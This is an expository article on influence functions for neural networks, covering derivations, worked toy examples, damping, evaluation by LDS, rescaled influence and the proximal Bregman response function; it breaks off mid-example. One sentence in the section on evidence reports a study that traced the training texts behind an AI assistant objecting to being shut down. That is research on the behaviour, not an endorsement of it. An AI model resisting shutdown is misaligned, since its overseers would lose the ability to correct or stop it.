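# Influence functions in deep learning: what they compute and why they work

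## What an influence function computes and why its success needs explaining

In machine learning, an influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. It needs only the trained model and the data, so researchers can use it without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. Since 2017, researchers have applied it to neural networks to trace predictions back to training examples, find mislabelled data and study how large language models generalise from their training text.

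The textbook proof covers models that have a single best setting of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Deep networks don't have one, and engineers usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum of the loss. The estimates are still often useful, and researchers have proposed several competing mathematical explanations.

### From the question to the formula

The direct way to learn what a model would have done without a given example is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again from the start, and comparing the two models. Each test requires a full training run, so testing every example in a set of a million requires a million runs. An influence function replaces this retraining with a calculation after the original run.

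A model with parameters θ is trained on N examples. Each example i has a loss ℓᵢ(θ), which grows as the model's output on that example gets worse. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ* that minimise the training loss L(θ), the average of these losses. The measurement m(θ) is the quantity whose change we want to predict. It is usually the loss on a query, an input of interest, but it can be any differentiable function of θ.

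An example is either in the training set or out of it, and one cannot differentiate a switch. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, use the standard way round this, an interpolated loss that lowers the weight of example k gradually:

L(θ) − ε × ℓₖ(θ)

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary training loss. At ε = 1/N example k contributes nothing, and the same parameters minimize this loss and the loss on the other N − 1 examples. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize the loss for a given ε. The response, r, is the rate at which θ(ε) changes with ε at ε = 0.

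Finding r requires the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a function, written ∇, is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and at a minimum every slope is zero. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Its entries give the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter changes. The eigenvalues of H, called curvatures, measure how sharply the loss bends along particular directions in parameter space.

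Since θ(ε) is a minimum of the interpolated loss, the gradient there is zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε × ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. By the chain rule ∇L changes at the rate H × r. The other term contributes −∇ℓₖ(θ*), because everything else in it still carries a factor of ε. So H × r = ∇ℓₖ(θ*), which gives

r = H⁻¹ × ∇ℓₖ(θ*)

Multiplying a change in the parameters by the Hessian H gives the resulting change in the gradient. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ does the reverse and gives the parameter change that causes a given change in the gradient. When a training example is removed, the gradients of the remaining examples no longer sum to zero. H⁻¹ converts the missing gradient into the parameter change that makes them sum to zero again. For a given gradient, this change is larger in directions where the curvature is lower.

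Removal means ε = 1/N, so the parameters move by about r/N, and the measurement changes by about

(1/N) × ∇m(θ*) · r

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A positive result means that removing the example raises the measurement. If the measurement is the loss on a query, a positive number therefore marks an example that had been helping.

### A model with one parameter

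In a simple example, the model is a single number θ, and its loss on each of four targets x (1, 2, 3 and 6) is ½(θ − x)². Each loss has slope θ − x, and the slopes sum to zero at the mean of the targets, so θ* = 3. Each loss has second derivative 1, so H = 1.

Removing the target 6 leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, so retraining moves θ from 3 to 2, a change of exactly −1. The gradient of the removed example's loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and the response is also −3, so the formula gives a change of a quarter of that, −0.75. For a query with target 5, retraining raises the loss from 2 to 4.5, a rise of 2.5. The slope of the query loss at θ = 3 is −2, so the formula gives a rise of ¼ × (−2) × (−3) = 1.5.

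The gap comes from two linear approximations. The formula approximates the curved path of θ(ε) with a straight line, which ends at 2.25 instead of 2. It also approximates the query's loss curve with its tangent at θ = 3. At θ = 2.25 the actual query loss would have risen by 1.78, so the straight path accounts for about 0.72 of the 1.0 gap and the tangent for the other 0.28.

| Target removed | Change in θ, retraining | Change in θ, formula | Change in query loss, retraining | Change in query loss, formula |
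|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.50 | −1.11 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.25 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −0.75 | +2.50 | +1.50 |

The predicted sizes are wrong, but the order of the examples is right. The error in θ also shrinks quickly with more data. In this model, the true change in θ is N/(N − 1) times the predicted change, a factor of 1.33 for four examples and about 1.00002 for 55,000.

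### From robust statistics to neural networks

Diagnostics of this kind go back to robust statistics, the study of how much an estimate depends on individual observations. Jaeckel described the related infinitesimal jackknife in 1972, Hampel published on the influence curve in 1974, and Cook published on influential observations in regression in 1977. The problems were small; one classic paper had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

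*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the tool to modern machine learning. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix by using only its products with vectors. Each product takes roughly as much computation as a gradient, and repeated products are enough to find H⁻¹ × ∇m for one query. After that, each training example requires only one gradient and one dot product. Koh and Liang defined ε as weight added to an example, which gives their formula a minus sign and makes removal ε = −1/N. Many later papers keep that convention, so a positive score in them often marks a harmful example.

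Their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining. For logistic regression, a classifier whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified digit. They also showed that leaving out H⁻¹ in a logistic regression that separates 1s from 7s made every training image with the query's label look helpful, when many were harmful.

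The evidence for deep networks in 2017 came from one test, on a convolutional model with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 training steps the model had not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang added 0.01 to every eigenvalue. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This test was easier than leave-one-out retraining as defined above, because they resumed training from the finished parameters rather than from scratch. Their other demonstrations mostly used convex models. They found mislabelled emails with logistic regression, and when they flipped an image classifier's predictions by subtly altering training images, they trained only the network's top layer, which is equivalent to logistic regression.

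### What the derivation requires and deep networks lack

The notation θ(ε) makes sense only if the minimum is unique. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has many minima. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that the one training reaches depends on where it starts and how the optimiser moves. "The minimum without example k" therefore describes a set of models.

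When a loss has many minima, its Hessian usually has no inverse. Suppose the one-parameter model instead had two parameters, a and b, and output their sum. Every pair that adds up to 3 would be a minimum. The loss would have curvature 2 (per unit of squared distance) in the direction where a and b increase equally, and curvature zero in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. A direction with zero curvature is called flat. It gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue, and a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) treats non-invertible Hessians as a known property of neural networks in general.

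The derivation also assumes that training has converged, because it starts by setting the gradient to zero. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes modern networks as typically stopping at parameters that are "neither optimal nor stationary". Away from a minimum, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature moves the parameters towards a point where the loss is highest along that direction.

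Koh and Liang partially defended using influence functions before training has converged. They considered changing the weight of one example at an unconverged point and then taking a Newton step, which jumps to the stationary point of the local quadratic approximation. To leading order, this step is the sum of a term from unfinished training, which is the same for every example, and the influence estimate. Comparisons between examples therefore still make sense close to a minimum, though this argument, like the original, needs an invertible Hessian.

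The derivation also treats the trained model as a fixed function of the data. Real training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained several models on each of many random subsets of a dataset, then divided the variance due to the random seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. For two language models, it was 0.39 (GPT-2 on WikiText-2) and 0.19 (BERT on QNLI, a sentence-pair task). Removing a single example changes the data far less than drawing a new random subset does, so its effect is even harder to distinguish from the effect of the seed.

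Last, the formula is a derivative, so it is accurate only for small changes. This is probably the mildest of the difficulties for one example among many thousands, but it becomes serious for large groups. Koh and Liang left open how to handle removing, say, all patients from one hospital.

### The usual repairs

Practitioners fix the inversion problem with two changes to H. They first replace it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters:

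G = Jᵀ × Hᵧ × J

Here J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, Jᵀ is its transpose (rows and columns swapped), and Hᵧ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The full Hessian has another term, which can be negative, for the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For example, if a model has output θ², target 1 and loss ½(θ² − 1)², the exact second derivative at θ = 0.5 is −0.5, while the Gauss–Newton value is 1. G has no negative eigenvalues whenever the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models) are.

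G can still have zero eigenvalues, so practitioners use damping: they add a positive constant λ to every curvature and invert G + λI, where I is the identity matrix. A curvature of 0.001 has an inverse of 1,000, which falls to about 91 with λ = 0.01. The inverse of a curvature of 10 barely changes. Damping therefore limits movement along flat directions and has little effect along steep ones. Zhu and Cangelosi's review of the field, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), presents the damped Gauss–Newton matrix as the more robust substitute for H in deep learning, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the approximation standard practice.

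These repairs guarantee that the calculation has an answer, but it is less clear whether that answer still addresses the original question. In the one-parameter model, the output is θ itself, so G equals H and using G changes nothing. But damping of λ = 1 halves the predicted change from −0.75 to −0.375, when the true change is −1. The value of λ doesn't follow from the question about removal. Researchers often choose it as a tuning parameter, and different choices give different predictions.

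### The usual tests

The oldest check follows the definition. It retrains the model without each of a chosen set of examples and correlates the actual changes with the predicted ones. For large networks, seed noise makes the result hard to interpret. Other checks avoid retraining, such as judging whether the top-ranked examples seem relevant, or planting wrong labels and testing whether the scores can be used to find them. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) objected in *TRAK* that inspection is subjective, since two images can look alike without either affecting how the model treats the other, and that results on a side task, such as finding wrong labels, may depend too much on the task.

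They proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard test. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train models on each.
2. Record the measurement for each subset, averaged over several seeds where the budget allows.
3. Predict the same measurement by adding up the individual scores, on the assumption that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects.
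4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual values across the subsets, and average it over queries.

In the one-parameter model there are six ways to keep two of the four targets. Keeping 1 and 2 raises the query loss by 4.125, but the formula predicts only 1.5, the sum of its changes for removing 3 and 6. Despite this error, the six predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is a perfect 1. The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't penalize errors in their size that leave the order unchanged.

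Computing the LDS also takes many training runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets with several seeds each; at five seeds, that is 500 runs. Noise in the retrained models lowers the score even when the predictions are good, so a middling LDS can mean a poor method or too few seeds. Vary and colleagues derive a correction for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which implies that when the noise ratio is 3.43, a perfect method would score at most about 0.77 with five seeds per subset and about 0.48 with one.

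### The puzzle

The evidence so far is mixed. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that influence estimates in deep learning often failed to predict the results of retraining, and they called influence functions fragile. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledged the poor match and reinterpreted their estimates as approximations to the proximal Bregman response function instead, which describes a more local change to the trained model. They then applied the damped formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found patterns that make sense. For example, when the query was an AI assistant objecting to being shut down, the most influential texts for the largest model shared the query's theme but few of its words.

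Sensible-looking results are weak evidence on their own, for the reason Park and colleagues gave. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether influence scores pick out those sentences. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

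The derivation of the influence function formula fails for deep networks, and the repairs change the formula's value, but the repaired formula still finds training data relevant to what the model does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call its effectiveness "perhaps surprising" given the assumptions behind it. If the repaired formula does not estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining, what does it estimate, and why is that quantity useful?

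## Influence as the derivative of an optimum, and its error when data are really removed

In the classical account, the influence function is the derivative of the best-fitting parameters with respect to the weight on an example. This account requires weaker assumptions than many people suppose. For simple models, statisticians also know fairly precisely how much the derivative underestimates the effect of actually removing the example.

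### An estimator as a function of a distribution

We can think of a dataset as a distribution that puts equal mass on each of its examples. A rule for fitting a model, such as "take the mean" or "minimise the average loss", is then a function T that takes a distribution D and returns parameters T(D). Frank Hampel's idea was to differentiate this function. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, give the definition from a 1986 book by Hampel and his co-authors. Move a small fraction ε of the mass onto one point z, and measure how fast the estimate changes:

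IF(z) = the limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε) × D + ε × δ_z) − T(D)] / ε

Here δ_z is the distribution with all its mass on z. When T minimises the average loss, the limit is −H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z). This is the response r with its sign reversed, because Hampel's definition adds mass at z, while r measures the effect of removing it. In the one-parameter model, T is the mean, and moving a fraction ε of the mass onto the target 6 shifts the mean from 3 to 3 + 3ε, so that target's influence in Hampel's sense is 3 and its response is −3.

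Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife applies the same derivative to a finite sample. The ordinary jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn, usually to measure uncertainty. The infinitesimal version gives each observation a weight, starting at 1, and replaces the recomputation with the derivative of the estimate with respect to that weight. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, treat "infinitesimal jackknife" and "influence function" as synonyms. Cook's diagnostics measure the effect of deleting an observation from a linear regression, which an exact formula gives without refitting. Cui (2026) recalls in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* that if the sample grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, the effect of deleting a point, suitably scaled, converges to Hampel's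 influence function, which depends on that point alone.

The von Mises expansion, a form of Taylor expansion, connects the derivative with a real change of dataset. To first order, going from D to a nearby distribution changes the estimate by the average of IF(z) over the new distribution minus its average over D. In the one-parameter model, IF(z) = z − 3. Its average is −1 over the targets 1, 2 and 3, and 0 over all four, so the expansion predicts a change of −1 when 6 is removed. The formula in the previous section gave −0.75 because it follows a different path. The interpolated loss removes the quarter of the mass on the target 6 without reassigning it, while Hampel's path moves that mass to the other three targets. Both paths end at the same model, but their tangents at the start give different predictions. Hampel's tangent is exact here only because a mean is linear in the distribution,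 which most estimators are not.

### The theory does not need convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a prevalent misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. The derivation rests on the implicit function theorem, which concerns only a point and its surroundings. If the gradient of the training loss is zero at θ* and the Hessian there is invertible, then for every ε close enough to zero, the interpolated loss has exactly one stationary point near θ*. That point moves smoothly with ε, at the rate r that the formula gives. If θ* is a strict local minimum, the moving point is a local minimum too, and the formula describes how it shifts regardless of how many other minima the loss has.

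To see this in the running example, let the model output θ² instead of θ, with the same four targets and squared error. The training loss then has two separate minima, at θ = ±√3 ≈ ±1.73, so it is not convex. The curvature at each is 12. When we remove the target 6, the formula predicts that the right-hand minimum shifts by −0.22 and the left-hand one by +0.22. The minima actually move to ±√2, which are shifts of −0.32 and +0.32. At both minima, the predicted change in the output θ² is −0.75 and the true change is −1, just as in the convex model.

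The Hessian must be assumed invertible separately, because a strict minimum doesn't guarantee it. For example, the loss ¼θ⁴ has a strict minimum at zero, where its curvature is also zero. If an example's loss has nonzero slope g there, subtracting ε times that loss moves the minimum to about the cube root of ε × g. The cube root has infinite slope at ε = 0, so the minimum has no finite derivative there. The theorem also doesn't specify how close to zero ε has to be, so showing that a full removal is a small enough change requires a separate argument.

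### What changes when the example really goes

Much of the error comes from the Hessian. The influence function uses the curvature of the loss on all the data, including the example that is about to disappear. A Newton step started from the trained parameters uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. It is simplest to compare them with sums of losses instead of averages. Let H be the Hessian of the summed loss, Hᵢ the part that example i contributes, and gᵢ the gradient of that example's loss. The predicted parameter changes are then

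- influence function: H⁻¹ × gᵢ
- Newton step: (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹ × gᵢ

In the one-parameter model, each target contributes a curvature of 1, so H = 4. The target 6 has a gradient of −3. If it is removed, the influence estimate of the parameter change is −3/4 = −0.75, while the Newton step, which uses the curvature of the three remaining targets, gives −3/3 = −1. The Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. For other losses, its error comes from the change in curvature between the old and new parameters.

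For linear models, a single number converts one prediction into the other. With squared error, an example with input vector x contributes the matrix x × xᵀ to the Hessian, and its gradient is a multiple of x. A standard identity for inverting a matrix after such a change, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

(H − x × xᵀ)⁻¹ × x = H⁻¹ × x / (1 − h), where h = xᵀ × H⁻¹ × x

Statisticians call h the leverage of the example. It measures how much of the curvature along the example's direction comes from that example. In logistic regression, h has an extra factor p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability. In the one-parameter model, each target supplies a quarter of the curvature, so h = 1/4 and −0.75/(1 − 1/4) = −1.

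Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proposed using this correction routinely in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. Their rescaled influence is the Newton step for removing one example, which in linear and logistic regression is the ordinary influence divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the correction can only enlarge the estimate, which explains why influence functions tend to underestimate. A leverage of 0.01 increases the estimate by about 1%, while a leverage of 0.9 increases it tenfold. The leverages sum to at most the number of parameters d, so the average over n examples can't exceed d/n. This bound is about 0.01 for one of their datasets, which has 40,000 film reviews with 512 features, and about 0.80 for another, which has 4,137 emails with 3,294 features.

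### Why the effects of a group do not add up

Koh and Liang had left open how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing large groups of training examples. Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang studied this question in 2019. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, they found that the summed influences of a group usually underestimated the effect of removing it, but correlated strongly with the true effects and so ranked groups well. Koh and his co-authors could not explain why both patterns held across so many datasets. They also found that a Newton step for the whole group estimated the effect much more accurately.

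The one-parameter model shows where the sum goes wrong. Each entry below is a change in θ.

| Targets removed | Retraining | Newton step for the group | Sum of rescaled influences | Sum of influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 3 and 6 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | +1.50 | +1.50 | +1.00 | +0.75 |

The target 3 is at the mean, so removing it alone changes nothing, and any method that adds up individual effects gives it a score of zero. But removing it leaves fewer targets to average, so removing 6 then moves the mean by 1.5 instead of 1. A sum of individual scores misses this interaction because each score assumes that every other example is still there.

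Duplicates make the error much larger. Suppose a linear regression contains two identical examples, each with leverage 0.45, and the influence function predicts a parameter change v for each. Their summed influence is 2v. Rescaling each one separately gives a total of 2v/0.55, or about 3.6v, which is still too small because the remaining copy limits the change when only one is removed. Removing both takes away 90% of the curvature in their direction, so the true change is 2v/0.1 = 20v.

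Researchers still like sums because, with additive scores, they can find the k examples whose removal has the largest predicted effect just by sorting the list, whereas a Newton step for groups needs a new inverse Hessian for every group tested. Rescaled influence is a compromise that keeps the sum and corrects each term for its own leverage.

In 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this compromise on logistic regressions trained on fixed features of images, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, some at random and some in clusters, and then refitted the model. Summed rescaled influence tracked the true changes closely on almost every dataset, about as well as the Newton step, while ordinary influence usually fell short. When they shrank the film-review dataset, ordinary influence became less accurate and rescaled influence mostly stayed accurate.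 On a dataset of dog and fish images with more features than examples, ordinary influence became accurate only under strong regularisation, which adds a fixed curvature that remains whichever examples are removed.

These results also largely explain the 2019 findings. If most examples have similar leverage, ordinary influence is roughly a constant fraction of the true effect, which produces both the underestimate and the good ranking. The ranking can fail when leverages vary. In a cat-versus-dog classification task, the ratio of predicted to actual effect differed so much between groups chosen in different ways that ordinary influence ranked them in the wrong order.

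The theorem behind the method compares rescaled influence with the Newton step, not directly with retraining. It assumes convex losses, no single example that dominates the curvature in any direction, and little overlap between the directions of different examples. The pair of duplicates above violates the last condition. For linear regression on Gaussian data, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate informally that the gap in a predicted measurement grows like k²√d/n², for groups of up to about n/√d examples. The comparable older guarantee for ordinary influence grows like k²d⁴/n² and covers groups of only about n/d². With n = 10,000 examples and d = 100 parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is 1,000 examples for rescaled influence and one for ordinary influence.

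### How fast the errors grow

Error bounds for the Newton step used to require global strong convexity, meaning that the curvature stays above a fixed positive level at every setting of the parameters. Logistic regression doesn't satisfy this, because each example's curvature carries the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. A penalty of strength λ on large parameters restores a minimum curvature, but the older bounds then contain 1/λ³, and the best λ for prediction is typically around d/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that the older bounds then grow in proportion to k²n/d², so they get looser with more data even though the actual error shrinks.

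Their 2026 theorem needs conditions only near the Newton step. Suppose the Hessian of the loss on the retained examples changes so little along the step that the gradient at the endpoint has norm at most a small number c. Suppose also that the curvature is at least 1/C within a ball around the endpoint. Moving a distance s away from the endpoint then raises the outward slope by at least s/C, so the loss must be rising beyond a distance of c × C. If the ball's radius is larger than c × C, the ball contains a local minimum within that distance of the endpoint. This minimum is the retrained model when the loss is convex. The theorem also guarantees that it exists for a non-convex loss, but a training run might not find it.

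To see what this implies in numbers, Rubinstein and Hopkins worked through logistic regression with Gaussian features and no regularisation, where both k and d are much smaller than √n. They proved upper and lower limits that match, apart from logarithmic factors, for the distance in parameter space:

| Distance between | Random group of k | Worst group of k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
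| Influence and Newton step | (k^1.5 × d^0.5 + k^0.5 × d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 × d^1.5)/n² |

When the model has many more parameters (d) than the group has examples (k), the influence error exceeds the Newton error by a factor of about √(d/k), or roughly ten for one example and 100 parameters. The absolute error can still be small. Removing one typical example moves the parameters by about √d/n, and the influence estimate is off by about d^1.5/n², so the relative error is around d/n, the same size as the average leverage. For random groups much larger than d, the Newton step's error is smaller by a factor of about √(k/d), because the step accounts for the loss of a fraction k/n of the curvature. For the worst groups of that size, both errors scale as k²/n², so the advantage may disappear.

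The same analysis showed that rescaled influence corrects for the curvature lost by removing each example itself, but not for the general loss of curvature when many others are removed too. For large random groups, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore also multiply the sum by n/(n − k), which brings it about as close to retraining as the Newton step is. They confirmed the improvement on synthetic data and on film reviews. The synthetic test had 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, which is outside the range of the theorem because √n is only 256. This is mild evidence that the result extends beyond that range. With very little data, the extra factor overshoots because the loss of each example's own curvature is counted twice. For removing 3 and 6 in the one-parameter model, it gives −2, while the true change is −1.5.

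Cui studied the case in which the number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together, which describes models with about as many parameters as examples. The classical limit breaks down in this case because the effect of removing one example depends on all the others. For linear models with a convex loss, a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters) and Gaussian inputs, the individual effects are still complicated, but their overall distribution becomes predictable. Cui measured each effect as n times the squared distance between the original and the retrained parameters. For squared error, these values follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, multiplied by a constant proportional to the test error, so a model that predicts better has a narrower spread of influences. Logistic loss has no such simple formula, but the predicted distribution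 agreed well with a simulation with 4,000 parameters and 8,000 examples. Most examples had low or moderate influence, and the influential ones tended to lie near the boundary between the classes.

### Interactions through the measurement

Group effects can also fail to add up because the measurement is curved. Even if the parameter changes added perfectly, the loss on a query would not, since it bends as the parameters move. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* handles this by expanding the measurement m to second order. Let uᵢ be the response to example i, u the sum of the responses over the group, and M the Hessian of the measurement. The predicted change is

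(1/N) × ∇m · u + (1/(2N²)) × uᵀ × M × u

The second term is a sum over pairs of examples, and each pair contributes uᵢᵀ × M × uⱼ. When M has no negative curvatures, this is positive for two examples that push the model in similar directions. In logistic regression, two examples with similar inputs give a positive term if they share a label and a negative one if their labels differ. For someone choosing data to add, a positive term means the two examples are redundant, because the second lowers the loss by less than its own score suggests.

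This correction fixes only one of the two approximations that the first section separated. In the running example, summed influence predicts that removing the targets 1 and 2 lowers the query loss by 1.5. Adding the interaction term changes the predicted fall to 1.22, which is further from the 1.875 that retraining gives. The sum underestimated how far θ moves and ignored the curvature of the query loss, and these errors partly cancelled. Combining the second-order expansion with the Newton step gives exactly 1.875. A complete second-order expansion would have to include the curvature of both the path θ(ε) and the measurement.

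In neural networks, however, the partial correction did better. The paper compares predictions with retraining results for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. Adding only the interaction term gave the highest rank correlation in all six, with gains of up to 0.67 over summed influence. Also adding Basu, You and Feizi's earlier correction for the curvature of the path either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially, probably because the path is hard to expand reliably when the loss is not convex. The groups in these tests were made up of examples chosen to be similar, for which additive scores are known to fail, so the gains may be smaller for random groups.

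A larger experiment used the scores to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, each method selected 5% for each of seven tasks. Data chosen with the interaction term gave an average score of 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random data and 57.3 for the examples with the highest individual influence. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 19% with data chosen by individual influence and 47% with random data. In smaller tests on images of digits, the top-scoring examples came from only a few classes, which suggests that redundancy causes much of the damage. The language-model results show that the correction is useful for choosing data, but the experiment didn't test whether its numerical predictions are right.

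### What the account leaves open in deep networks

None of these refinements solves the problems that deep networks pose, the first of which is flat directions. In the two-parameter version of the running example, where the model outputs a + b, the response equation determines only that the changes in a and b sum to −3. The changes could be −1.5 each, or −3 and 0, or 100 and −103. The predicted output is the same in every case, but the influence on a measurement that depended on a alone would be undefined. Singh and colleagues use damping and later let λ shrink to zero, which selects the even split. This convention is reasonable, but it does not follow from the implicit function theorem.

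Large networks can also fit every training example exactly. Under squared error, each example's gradient is then zero, so the formula predicts that removing any one example changes nothing. But a network trained from scratch without that example may predict it incorrectly. Rescaling by leverage doesn't correct the estimate. If the examples' directions are independent and there is no regularisation, each example supplies all the curvature in a direction of its own, so its leverage is 1 and the rescaled formula divides zero by zero.

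The theorem also does not apply when training stops before reaching a minimum. If a run on the four targets stops at θ = 2.5, no curve of minima starts from that point as ε moves away from zero, so there is no curve to differentiate. One can still evaluate the formula there, but interpreting the result requires another argument.

Even when training converges, it can reach different minima. In the model that outputs θ², removing the target 6 moves the right-hand minimum from 1.73 to 1.41. A new run from a different starting point could instead settle at −1.41, changing the parameter by 3.15 rather than the 0.32 the theorem describes. Both minima give the same outputs in this model, but in a deep network they may not, and the derivative of one minimum does not indicate which minimum a new run will reach.

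## Influence as a small penalised change to the trained model

The classical account takes a derivative at a minimum of the training loss, but a network that stopped training early isn't at one. In 2022, Bae and colleagues looked for an objective whose solution the damped Gauss–Newton formula does approximate, rather than asking how well the formula approximates retraining. They called that solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the model obtained by starting from the trained model, whether or not training has converged, and raising the loss on one example while penalising every other change.

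### Building the objective

Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped. If we start from θₛ and minimise the training loss without example k, much of the resulting change may come from further training rather than from removing k. To isolate the effect of the example, we need an objective that θₛ already minimises when no example is removed.

Bae and colleagues get one from the Bregman divergence. Take a loss ℓ that is convex in the model's output y, and draw its tangent at the old output yₛ. The divergence is the height of the loss above that tangent at the new output:

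D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ) · (y − yₛ)

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so D is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For the squared loss ½(y − t)² with target t, the terms containing t cancel and leave D = ½(y − yₛ)². For cross-entropy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predicted probabilities from the old ones. In both cases, minimising D amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the true labels.

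The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N) × Σᵢ Dᵢ(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θₛ)) − ε × ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where fᵢ(θ) is the output on example i. The first term holds the outputs on the training data near their old values, the second raises the loss on example k, and the third holds the parameters near θₛ. At ε = 0 the minimum is θₛ itself, whether or not training had converged, and λ > 0 makes it the only one. At ε = 1/N, the subtracted loss cancels example k's own divergence except for a constant and a term linear in the output, so the example stops holding its output in place and only pushes it away from the target.

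The PBRF is exactly leave-one-out retraining if the model is linear in its parameters, has converged to a unique minimum, and λ = 0. At that minimum, the tangents subtracted in the first term add up to zero, so the output penalty is the training loss minus a constant. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the PBRF more generally as a leave-one-out influence with constrained predictions.

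### From the objective to the damped formula

Write δ = θ − θₛ for the parameter change and gₖ for the gradient of example k's loss at θₛ. Three local approximations turn the objective into one that can be solved by hand:

1. Treat the network as linear near θₛ, so that its outputs change by J × δ.
2. Approximate each divergence by a quadratic. The loss and its tangent have the same value and slope at the old output, so only the curvature remains. The average penalty becomes ½ × δᵀ × Jᵀ × Hᵧ × J × δ, which is ½ × δᵀ × G × δ.
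3. Replace example k's loss with its tangent, which contributes −ε × gₖ · δ and a constant.

The linearised objective is therefore

½ × δᵀ × G × δ − ε × gₖ · δ + (λ/2) × δᵀ × δ

Setting its gradient to zero gives (G + λI) × δ = ε × gₖ, and so

δ = ε × (G + λI)⁻¹ × gₖ

With ε = 1/N, this is the damped Gauss–Newton influence estimate. The derivation doesn't require the gradient of the training loss to be zero. The solution is unique even in a network with flat directions, because G has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive. For instance, in the two-parameter model that outputs a + b, the parameter penalty makes a and b change equally, whereas the classical derivation gives no basis for that choice.

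Bae and colleagues derived the corresponding derivative for the PBRF before linearisation, but only for linear models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proves it for any network that is smooth near θₛ. Differentiating the output penalty twice gives G plus terms involving the curvature of the network's outputs. Each of those terms is multiplied by the difference between the loss's slope at the new output and its slope at the old one. That difference is zero at θₛ, so G is the exact Hessian of the output penalty there. In the earlier example of a model with output θ², target 1 and θ = 0.5, the training loss has curvature −0.5 and the Gauss–Newton value is 1. The output penalty is ½(θ² − 0.25)², and its second derivative at 0.5 is also 1.

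On this account, the Gauss–Newton matrix and the damping are both part of the objective, whereas the classical account has to add them as corrections. *Steering by Influence* even describes the damped formula as the exact influence for a different object. This is correct for the derivative at ε = 0, but actually removing an example requires ε = 1/N, and the PBRF may not be linear in ε between those two values.

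### The one-parameter model, stopped early

Suppose training on the targets 1, 2, 3 and 6 stops at θ = 2.5 instead of reaching 3. With λ = 0.1, the PBRF for removing the target 6 minimises

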